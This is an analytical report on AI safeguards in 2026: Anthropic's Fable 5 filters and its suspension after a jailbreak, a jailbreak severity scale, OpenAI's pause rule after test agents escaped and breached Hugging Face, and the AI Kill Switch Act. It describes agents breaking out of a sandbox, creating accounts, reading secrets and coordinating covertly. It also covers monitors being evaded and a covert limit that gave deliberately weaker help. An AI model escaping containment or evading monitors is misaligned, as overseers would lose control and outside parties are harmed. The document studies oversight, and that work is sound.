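The Batch article argues that the filters made it impossible to measure Fable 5 directly. A score without filters measures a model the public can't use, and a score with them can change whenever Anthropic adjusts a classifier. The complaint is fair, but reporting both scores solves much of the problem. A scientist who compares them can see that Fable 5 is a poor choice for chemistry, which neither score would have shown alone.

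### Limits that users could not see

Anthropic disclosed in the 319-page system card for Fable 5 that the model would give deliberately weaker help with some work on building advanced AI, such as the infrastructure for training large models. Users would not be notified when this happened. Anthropic estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Researchers found the paragraph within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected the reactions, which were hostile even among people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. By June 10, Anthropic had agreed to make the restriction visible, and a spokesperson said the company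 had "made the wrong tradeoff".

With so little traffic involved, secrecy was never likely to be worth the loss of trust. It can make the filter harder to evade, because an attacker who sees a block knows to try another wording, while one who gets a plausible but poor answer may not realise that anything happened. But an innocent user doesn't realise it either. If the filter mistakes a medical researcher's project for frontier AI development, she may build on bad code and blame herself. She also can't report a false positive she doesn't know about, so Anthropic would lose one of the main ways to find its own errors.

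Requests of this kind now go to an Opus model with a notice. Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before any answer begins, so that repeated attempts cost attackers money. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage, because it charges only in the areas where its false-positive rates are lowest.

### The order of June 12

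On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 pm Eastern time, Anthropic received a US export-control directive barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. It did not affect the company's other models.

The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. A user's location wouldn't have been enough, because the order covered a Canadian working in Texas but not an American travelling in France. Many requests also reach the models through other companies' software, where Anthropic may not know who is typing. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for all users.

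In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the programmer Willison (2026) reports running a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute. The model replied until shortly before 7 pm Pacific time, about four and a half hours after the order. The service then returned an error recommending Opus 4.8.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Its *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the directive came from the Commerce Department. Export controls govern who may receive a technology, so the government aimed the order at a group of people. Legislators have proposed laws specifically for shutting down AI systems.

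The suspension could disrupt a company even if no employee had chosen Fable 5, because the model might be built into a sales platform, a code-management system or an automated agent. The firm suggested that customers find every connection to the model, disable or reroute it, and record when they did so. It also warned them to check compliance before moving work to a replacement model. Opus 4.8 could take over a lot of the work, but switching a customer's product to it at short notice still takes time and testing.

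### What the bypass proved

The order came after Amazon researchers reported a way to get past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. The government did not explain its concern in detail in its letter to Anthropic. As Anthropic understood it, the government believed it had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5.

Anthropic objected that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. After testing, it said that several weaker models, including some from other companies, could produce the same results as Fable 5 had in the report. In its view, the bypass had reached only the safety margin.

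Comparing Fable 5 with weaker models is a good way to judge what the Amazon researchers obtained, but it doesn't show how far someone else could have taken the same method. Filters were almost the only difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too dangerous for general use. An official who learns three days after launch that the filters have a flaw, and who has no agreed way to measure it, has some reason to act before the investigation is complete.

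Still, the order was very broad for what seems to have been a small fault. It also took Mythos 5 away from the people defending important software, even though Mythos 5 had no cybersecurity filters to bypass. The government may have had evidence it didn't publish, and most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had good reason to play the fault down. On the available evidence, a demand for a quick repair, backed by the threat of suspension, would have been more proportionate.

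The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30. Fable 5 came back on July 1, after almost 19 days offline. It had been available for three days before the suspension.

Anthropic also promised the government more access. Officials will be able to test models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before release. Anthropic will notify officials quickly of serious jailbreaks. If that works, officials should be able to ask for a repair before launch, when nobody depends on the model yet.

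### A repair that programmers paid for

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure covers only this technique, so it gives little idea of how the classifier would handle a different one. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic's own table classes debugging as benign, so the fix mostly inconvenienced people the policy never meant to block.

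Some users thought Anthropic had weakened Fable 5. The blogger paddo (2026) recalls in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that users complained in July that the model had become less intelligent, until an outside tester found that it was unchanged but a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. It is hard for a programmer who just needs working code to tell whether the model has been weakened or the task has gone to a different one.

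The next release allowed a cleaner measurement of the filters' effect because its two models had identical weights. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on September 1 that Claude Fable 5.1 was generally available, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. According to paddo, Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and Anthropic attributed the loss to cybersecurity filters acting on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

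The blog post also shows a weakness of fallbacks. In Anthropic's own attack tests, every successful attack ran on the fallback model. A fallback is safe only if the weaker model can't do serious harm with the requests it receives, so Anthropic has to reassess this whenever it switches to a more capable fallback. It had already switched once by then, moving biology requests from Opus 4.8 to the newer Opus 5.

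### Grading a jailbreak

The dispute in June was hard to resolve partly because the industry had no common way to say how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has drafted one for cybersecurity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up the work of experts |
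| Breadth | It works for one narrow target | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

The scores add up to a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) level, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easily it works. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise if, for example, nobody has a quick way to fix the problem.

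Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw before it was known would have been serious, because no other tool could find it. Today every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak gives an attacker nothing new and scores CJS-0.

If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon finding would also have scored at or near the bottom of the scale. That result is somewhat favorable to Anthropic, which proposed the scale just as its dispute with the government ended. But a measure of harm has to account for what an attacker gains, since otherwise every trivial bypass would count as an emergency.

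A more serious objection is that the baseline moves whenever a company releases a stronger model. Suppose a jailbreak of one model unlocks a skill that no public tool has, and a year later three rival models offer the same skill freely. The jailbreak's score drops to zero, although attackers now have more help overall. A company can use the scale to measure how much a flaw in its own model adds to the danger, but governments also need to know the total danger, which would require assessing all the models together.

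Anthropic has promised to begin deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to monitor reports around the clock. The scale is voluntary and still a draft, so a government could order another suspension over a jailbreak rated CJS-1.

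### Narrower filters from August

On August 7, Anthropic announced rewritten biology rules that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The new rules describe harmless uses in much more detail, and experts inside and outside the company commented on them before Anthropic retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then help people interpret laboratory results, understand symptoms and study biology, and do more for doctors and nurses.

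The size of the reduction shows how broad the original filter was. If the new classifier lets through only requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable, at least about 85% of the old filter's biology flags were wrong by the August standard, so its precision was at most about 15%. Anthropic had expected errors on roughly this scale and deliberately accepted them, though the people asking about their blood tests had neither expected nor chosen them.

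Professional biologists gained far less. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, and Anthropic says that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. It says this is because good and bad research can look the same for most of the process. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and those who developed the blood-pressure drug captopril began by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. When two laboratories do the same experiment for different reasons, a better-written rule can't separate them, though it can separate a student's question from a weapons programme.

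For those users, Anthropic has turned to verifying who they are instead of checking their text. Organisations can apply to its Cyber Verification Program or Life Sciences Verification Program, and those accepted get models with fewer restrictions. This is the obvious solution for dual-use work, and it would have helped many legitimate users at launch. But verification is slower than a classifier, and it is probably harder to get for a student, an independent researcher or a small company than for a large laboratory with a compliance department.

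Anthropic also added a check that runs after each response. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation for harm. The assessment covers the type of harm, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. The check takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

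A false-positive rate of 1% would be far too high for blocking. In a million conversations of which 1,000 were harmful, the check would catch about 780 and also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the flagged conversations would be harmful. The check is much more useful for deciding what reviewers should read first. Since June it has exposed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed, which suggests some of the harm Anthropic worries about is getting past the classifiers that run during the conversation.

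### Fable 5.2 and the November pause

Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, again as one model with two sets of safeguards. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that early tests produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with a drop of about 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If those two areas account for nearly all blocks, the figures imply that roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity:

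0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%

Programmers should therefore notice the improvement most. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses), exploit writing, and most biology research. Opus 4.8 handles the blocked cybersecurity requests, and Opus 5 handles the biology ones.

Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. That may be true if the classifier has improved, but a higher threshold would also have reduced blocks, and the figures for blocks alone don't show which happened. Outside testers could find out by attacking Fable 5.1 and 5.2 with equal effort.

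Three weeks later, on November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. According to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, the pause is meant to ensure that safety and security measures keep up with development.

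Amodei announced a separate delay in training at the same time. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, explains that Anthropic put off training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to make its models harder to steal and improve their alignment. It could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Misuse filters and protection against theft can improve independently, so Anthropic might reasonably end one delay before the other.

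According to Amodei, no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safeguards, security, monitoring and alignment, and was moving more than 100 others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a complete halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable, but argues that companies need to slow down enough to get through a dangerous period safely.

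The pause reverses Anthropic's choice in June to release Fable 5 with filters it knew were too broad rather than wait for better ones. The company had delayed a model before. *“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic had held Mythos back for four months for safety. But Fable 5 showed how much a hurried release can hurt users even when the filters stop most attacks. Biologists could use very little of the model they were paying for, and programmers lost some use of it because of an emergency repair.

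Holding back a model that nobody uses yet is also far less disruptive than withdrawing one that companies have built into their products. Customers lose possible benefits, but nothing they rely on stops working. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. But the pause is voluntary, and Anthropic will judge for itself when the filters have improved enough. That judgement would be easier to trust if the company published a target in advance for both kinds of error, including separate false-positive rates for biologists and programmers.

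## OpenAI's pause rule after the Hugging Face breach

Three months before Anthropic announced its pause, OpenAI adopted a more specific rule limiting how long its staff may let a suspicious run continue. The rule applies to models in training and testing inside the company. OpenAI introduced it after a breach in July 2026, when models under test got out of their test environment and into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Staff had investigated a warning in June and let the test continue.

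### The parts of a stop

A company can stop a chatbot by ending its answers. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, for example, it mainly had to refuse new requests. The models in OpenAI's test were working as agents, which use tools to run programs, change files and send requests to other computers, often for hours without a person approving each step. The effects of their actions can continue after a model stops writing, because a program it started may still be running and another agent may be able to use an account it created.

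A stop for agents therefore has several parts. The table's last column gives examples from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Part of the stop | What can happen without it | What OpenAI did in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt generation | The model keeps choosing new actions | Began stopping the test runs on July 19, and stopped all training and use of the main model on July 25 |
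| End sessions and prevent new ones | Software starts the agent again | Blocked the test from launching |
| Revoke credentials | Other agents use the same access | Removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created |
| Stop the machines and cut their connections | Programs that the agent started keep running | Shut down six pods (units of running software) that models had created, cut network access and began rebuilding the compromised cluster |
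| Deal with work under way | Half-finished changes and stray files stay in place | Disabled 311 file stores that agents had used to exchange messages |

These steps took days. An agent created one of the administrator accounts at 16:48 UTC on July 19, and staff deleted it at 00:55 on July 20, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs. By July 23, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, and OpenAI had locked the weights. Staff then found another version of the model, with little traffic, and shut it down on July 29.

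Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* explains that powerful AI systems have no single off switch, partly because they run across many computers. Control is also split between organisations. OpenAI can halt its own model, but it can't cancel a password that another company issued. When its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on July 20, they had to contact Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them.

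Some companies are trying to put more of these controls in one place. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's whole account, and blocks the credentials the agent needs. A narrow stop loses less of the work that was acceptable, but an operator who doesn't yet know which agent is responsible may need a broad one. OpenAI is building similar software for its own tests, so staff can halt all runs of a given type at once.

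In 2024, the Center for a New American Security proposed a more drastic control, in which AI chips would run only with a valid authorisation. That would come closest to a single off switch for the machines, but shutting off the chips wouldn't cancel a stolen password or repair a half-changed database. A stop also depends on the model not resisting it, and researchers don't yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

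### A late stop

The dates come mostly from OpenAI's technical report:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test doesn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After a second alert, staff take the affected software service offline and start rebuilding it |
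| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | The main attack begins |
| July 11 to 13 | The attack reaches its peak |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has had a security incident |
| July 19 | Another alert leads staff to start stopping the test runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI discovers that its own models were probably responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its involvement |

The June alert was correct. Staff traced the suspicious activity to agents in ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws, and learned that the agents were using the message board. They had enough information to stop the run but decided they didn't need to. Behaviour that looks like an attack is probably easy to dismiss in a test that involves attacking software.

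On July 5, staff treated the problem mainly as a compromised service. They removed shared credentials, blocked known weaknesses and let testing resume two days later. The agents found a new way out within a day. The people leading the response hadn't understood why the message board mattered, although another team had noticed it in May. The people who could have ordered a stop didn't have all the relevant facts that OpenAI had.

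OpenAI was still unaware of its role on July 17, when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. The alert that led to a stop came at 12:03 UTC on July 19. By 14:43, agents had read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Staff began stopping the runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. Stopping them may have limited the damage inside OpenAI, but the attack on Hugging Face had peaked almost a week earlier.

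OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published with the technical report, concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", while the report says only that they "could have".

### Two periods of 30 minutes

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) set out the new rule on August 18. It works in four steps:

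1. Small classifiers read the model's activations at every token and send anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works.
2. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing in this system.
3. If the activity probably violates a critical security boundary, the system pages safety, security and research staff at any hour.
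4. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitoring covers all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all tests that involve tools. For the more capable Astra models, it covers every use of tools.

Under the fourth step, a run pauses unless someone can make the case for continuing it. In June, the test continued because nobody made a strong enough case for stopping it. An engineer who receives a confusing alert at 3 am can now interrupt a colleague's expensive experiment without first proving that something is wrong.

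A simple calculation shows why doubt should usually lead to a pause. Let p be the probability that the alert is real, H the harm if a real breach continues, and C the cost of a needless pause. Pausing is better on average when

p × H > (1 − p) × C

or, rearranged,

p > C / (C + H)

If letting a real breach continue would do 99 times as much harm as a needless pause, staff should pause whenever the alert has more than a 1% chance of being real. Someone who is 95% sure the alert is false should still pause. Most people would probably find that hard without a rule, because 19 out of 20 such pauses would be unnecessary.

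The rule still depends on what staff count as a false positive. The June alert was accurate, since agents were probing the network, but staff could have called it false by arguing that probing was part of the test. The rule would have stopped the run only if "false" meant that the activity hadn't happened or that the agents had permission for it. OpenAI says it is defining which behaviours require escalation, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents, which should leave less room for argument.

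The July events also showed the need for a restart rule, since tests resumed on July 7 before anyone understood what the agents had been doing. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can approve a restart, and that it reviews each kind of work separately before allowing it again. Restarting a test should require at least as much evidence as ignoring an alert, because keeping a test paused for another day does little harm.

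### What an hour allows

The two periods add up to an hour between concerning activity surfacing and a pause. That is much less than the five and a half hours it took in July, but agents can do a lot in an hour. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, describes an investigation by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research. They identified about 1,200 agents that had sent 70,000 messages on the improvised board, and found that about 700 of them took part in the attack. If nearly all the messages date from July 7 to 13, the investigation's main focus, the agents together sent more than 400 an hour.

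Because the agents shared a message board, stopping one of them would also have achieved little once it had posted what it knew. Early on July 11, an important discovery was available to the other agents 26 minutes after one agent made it, so staff could have fully followed the new rule and still paused that agent too late.

The rule might have worked much better on July 19. If the 12:03 alert had paged staff under the new system, they would have had to pause the runs by 12:33 unless they could show that the alert was false. That was more than two hours before agents had read the 956 secrets. But the rule applies to the most severe alerts, and this one was only for unusual activity involving internal accounts, so it might not have qualified.

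An hour is therefore short enough if the monitor detects the early steps of an attack, but may be far too long if it detects only the last one. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. With that much warning, the hour would have made little difference.

The estimate is plausible but probably optimistic. OpenAI made it after the incident, and says it used hindsight to improve its monitoring methods so that they would detect the kinds of behaviour seen there. A monitor improved this way should do well on the same incident, but the next one may be quite different.

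Axios reports results from Anthropic on a test of its monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. Half of the attacks escaped the monitor in all ten trials, and it caught only eight every time. The attacks were specially designed, so the results don't apply directly to OpenAI's monitor or to agents that make little effort to hide. But even a strict pause rule can't help when the monitor raises no alert.

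OpenAI's monitor also relies partly on what a model writes about its own reasoning. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this text doesn't always reflect a model's real aims, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in it. But Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

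In July, OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, but it used them mostly on internal coding work and its most important training runs, and not on the tests that led to the breach. Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers had likewise not covered its contractors' chats. Extending a monitor to every run that uses tools may help more than shortening the time limit from 30 minutes to 20.

### The cost of watching and pausing

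Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation that OpenAI uses to run the monitored models, though the figure varies widely between tasks. Anthropic estimates that its final classifier system adds about 1%, but that system looks for weapons information in one exchange at a time, while OpenAI's has to follow long sequences of actions and assess whether the agent had permission for them.

An overhead of 20% is substantial for a company that is always short of computing power. It also gives every AI company a reason to exempt runs that seem harmless, which is why the tests in July were not monitored. OpenAI has nevertheless extended the monitoring to all tool use by the version of Astra that customers use.

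The pauses were probably more expensive. OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened its test environments and extended its monitoring. OpenAI reports that it held back its largest planned training run for longer, restarting it on August 28, and that any work with Astra that didn't meet the new safeguards also had to wait. Managers chose these pauses after the breach, not under the 30-minute rule, which is meant to catch a problem early enough that a short pause of one run is sufficient.

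### Stopping without a person

OpenAI says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". For now, people decide when to shut down, as The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) points out. As an intermediate step, the company is working on software that would end a test if the staff it paged didn't respond within a short time. The software wouldn't prevent staff who do respond from making the wrong decision.

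Automatic shutdown would remove the second 30-minute period and the temptation to explain an alert away, as staff seem to have done in June. The main objection is that monitors make mistakes, and without a person to check the alert, every serious false alarm would interrupt someone's work.

Long tasks would suffer most. Suppose the monitor has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm in any given hour, and each alarm ends the task. A task that needs one hour has a 0.1% chance of being interrupted. For a task that needs 100 hours, the chance is

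1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

The longer task also loses more work to interruptions. If every interruption destroys all the work so far, the average loss is about two seconds for the one-hour task and about 4.7 hours for the 100-hour task. If the agent saves its progress every hour, the average loss on the longer task falls to about three minutes.

Stopping an agent partway through a task can cause problems even if its progress is saved. An agent moving a company's records may leave some in the old system and some in the new one, and an agent repairing a security flaw may leave the system exposed. Engineers can reduce this risk by making each change complete or reversible before the next one starts, but they have to set this up before an emergency.

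OpenAI's monitor for Astra can already stop customers' tasks automatically. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that another company's software runs through the API stops. The monitor can mistakenly stop long-running tasks and, OpenAI warns, work that has no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Such a mistake usually affects a single customer's task, while a mistaken stop inside OpenAI could interrupt a training run on thousands of machines.

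The best approach is probably to pause the agent automatically after the most severe alerts, then have a person decide whether to resume it or shut it down. A pause that preserves the agent's work is easy to reverse, so the monitor doesn't need to be nearly as accurate as it would for a permanent shutdown. The software should also cut the agent's network access and suspend its credentials, because programs the agent has already started may keep running. People would still have to decide what to do about half-finished work, but they could take more than 30 minutes because the agent would no longer be acting.

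### The missing logs

Outsiders can't check most of OpenAI's account because the company hasn't released its full logs. House Democrats Greg Casar and Doris Matsui were among the lawmakers who asked for information in August. OpenAI replied that it was developing "automated shutdown capabilities" but did not supply a log of the hack, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026).

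In a letter of September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient. He objected that METR and Redwood Research had only six days of supervised access and could not investigate the message boards in May or the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after July 13. Their investigation therefore left out the first warnings and the eventual stop, two of the most useful periods for judging how OpenAI responds to an alarm.

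Casar also asked about reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests. He said OpenAI had not confirmed or denied these reports in any document. Under the new rule, neither 30-minute period begins if the monitor is off. Casar set a deadline of September 15.

OpenAI has good reason not to publish all its logs, which probably contain attack methods that others could copy and private data from the companies its agents reached. But it could give independent investigators confidential access to all the logs from May to July. They could run the current monitor on those logs to check whether it gives a day's warning and how many false alarms it raises on ordinary runs from the same weeks. OpenAI hasn't given a false-alarm rate with its estimate, and nobody can sensibly decide how much to automate without one.

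*A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, also sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due by October 1, and called it reckless to have continued testing after detecting the behaviour. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that OpenAI told CyberScoop it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed the company in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. Within days of OpenAI's announcement in July, some members of Congress proposed the AI Kill Switch Act to let the government order a stop itself.

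## Laws that would require a shutdown capability

The AI Kill Switch Act would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order them to do so. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the bill in the House of Representatives on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is a draft dated July 13 that Lieu's office published. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) gives the same thresholds and penalties for the introduced version, but other wording may have changed.

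At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress starts in January. If that fails, he will have to reintroduce it, but he will probably have more influence then, because House Democrats elected him to their fourth-highest post on November 18 and will control the House from January.

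### Which companies the bill covers

The draft bill applies to a company that meets three conditions. The company must run an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at US cloud prices, or a product that incorporates such a system. It must offer the system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface. It and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. The bill exempts companies that provide a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

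A company could therefore spend billions training a model without being covered by the law, as long as it sold nothing. The law may also not cover new models at first. Fable 5 went on sale in June 2026, so Anthropic earned nothing from it in 2025. If the $500 million has to come from the model itself, the law could not have applied to Fable 5 before 2027. If revenue from older Claude models counts, Anthropic could qualify immediately, and its duties would extend to its new models. Counting older models makes more sense, because a company's newest model is usually its most capable. DHS could settle this when it revises the definitions, which it would have to do within 90 days of the law's enactment and every year afterwards.

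### What companies would have to build

DHS would also have 90 days to write rules requiring each company to maintain four capabilities:

1. Stop inference, the computation by which a model produces its answers and actions.
2. End users' access to the system.
3. Suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or DHS believes could lead to a serious incident, or to a violation of the law or the company's terms of service.
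4. Shut the system down.

The draft does not explain how shutting down a system differs from stopping inference. The difference matters for agents because a company with all four capabilities on the list could still be slow to remove the accounts and programs its agents had created, as OpenAI was in July.

DHS must also consider requiring gentler measures, though its final rules could leave them out. A company might slow the model's output, reduce its computing power, disable one of its abilities, suspend it, or move the work that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. For example, if an agent started misusing its web access, the company could turn off browsing and let people keep using the chatbot.

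DHS has 90 days to write the binding rules but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut down a system, so companies might have to design their controls before they see the standards.

### Incidents, orders and appeals

DHS can issue an emergency order only after it determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. The draft lists four kinds:

| Kind of incident | Minimum harm |
|---|---|
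| The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down | None |
| The system does something its developer or operator did not intend | 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
| The system conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | None |
| "Loss of control": the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or getting access to its own weights without permission | None |

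None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming or "other structured testing".

The draft's definition of loss of control is very broad. If a programming agent told to fix a bug switches off a security check without permission, that could qualify even if the programmer notices and restores the check a minute later. A company with millions of users might have thousands of such incidents, and would have to report each one to DHS within 15 days of learning about it. The draft uses the same definition for reporting and for shutdown orders. A low bar is reasonable for reporting, because small failures can be warnings of large ones, but it is harder to defend as the condition for a shutdown order.

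The order must be proportionate to the incident. A company that receives one must preserve the model's weights and telemetry (records of what the system did), notify users where practicable, and confirm to DHS that it has complied. DHS must then verify the company's compliance itself and report to Congress on the incident and the order.

A company can appeal in two ways:

| Step | Time limit | Effect on the order |
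|---|---|---|
| The company asks DHS to reconsider | 48 hours after the order | The order stays in force |
| DHS answers | Five days after the request | If DHS does not answer, the request fails |
| The company asks the federal appeals court in Washington, DC to review the order | 60 days after the order | The draft has no rule on this |

If this timetable had applied to the order that took Fable 5 offline on June 12, Anthropic would have had until June 14 to ask for reconsideration. Any answer would have come by June 19, 11 days before the government lifted the controls on June 30. The internal appeal is therefore fast enough to be useful, but the officials who issued the order would also decide whether it was a mistake.

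Penalties can reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. At the revenue threshold of $500 million a year, a company earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the higher penalty would be ruinous. It has less force against a much larger company:

$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion

A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from a model would lose more revenue by switching it off than it would pay under the maximum penalty. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to enforce the order, and few companies would openly defy a judge. But a penalty set as a share of revenue would be a stronger deterrent.

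### Would the law have applied to the Hugging Face breach?

The breach that prompted the bill probably would not have counted as a covered incident, because the draft excludes structured testing. OpenAI stated that the breach "occurred during an internal evaluation which prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation". Lieu (2026) himself, in *AI is already too powerful*, describes a model that broke out of a cybersecurity test to look for the answer key.

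A government lawyer could argue that the agents had left the test by the time they reached Hugging Face. The draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and another company's servers were not part of that environment. But the draft does not define "other structured testing", and the agents were still trying to complete the test when they broke in.

The breach would also have to fit one of the four kinds of incident. Loss of control is the closest, because the agents got around restrictions without permission. But the definition depends on an unintended goal, and OpenAI had given the agents the goal of passing the test. The drafters could cover such cases by adding unauthorised methods to the definition.

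It is also unclear whether the bill covers a model that OpenAI had not released. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers only systems that a company offers to others. But the draft includes that condition in its definition of a covered company, not in its definition of the technology. OpenAI's sales of other models might therefore bring its unreleased ones under the law.

Even if the law had applied, it would have done little to stop the attack, which peaked a week before OpenAI discovered that its own models were probably responsible. OpenAI would have had until August 4 to report the incident, which it announced on July 21. The law would have been more useful afterwards, because DHS could have subpoenaed the logs that OpenAI did not give to members of Congress.

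Excluding tests makes sense because companies might run fewer of them if every successful attack counted as an incident under the law. A narrower exclusion would keep that protection. A test could lose its exemption once it affects a computer that the company has no permission to use.

### The Fable 5 suspension and the bill

When Lieu introduced the bill, he also cited Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Congressman Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The two models were suspended because Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's filters. That flaw fits the definition even less well than the breach does, because the model did not resist a shutdown or hide anything from a monitor, and nobody reported deaths or large losses.

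If the bypass counted as a loss of control because a jailbroken model pursues a goal its developer did not intend, so would every successful jailbreak, including those that reach only harmless material. The researchers were probably also doing structured testing, which the draft excludes.

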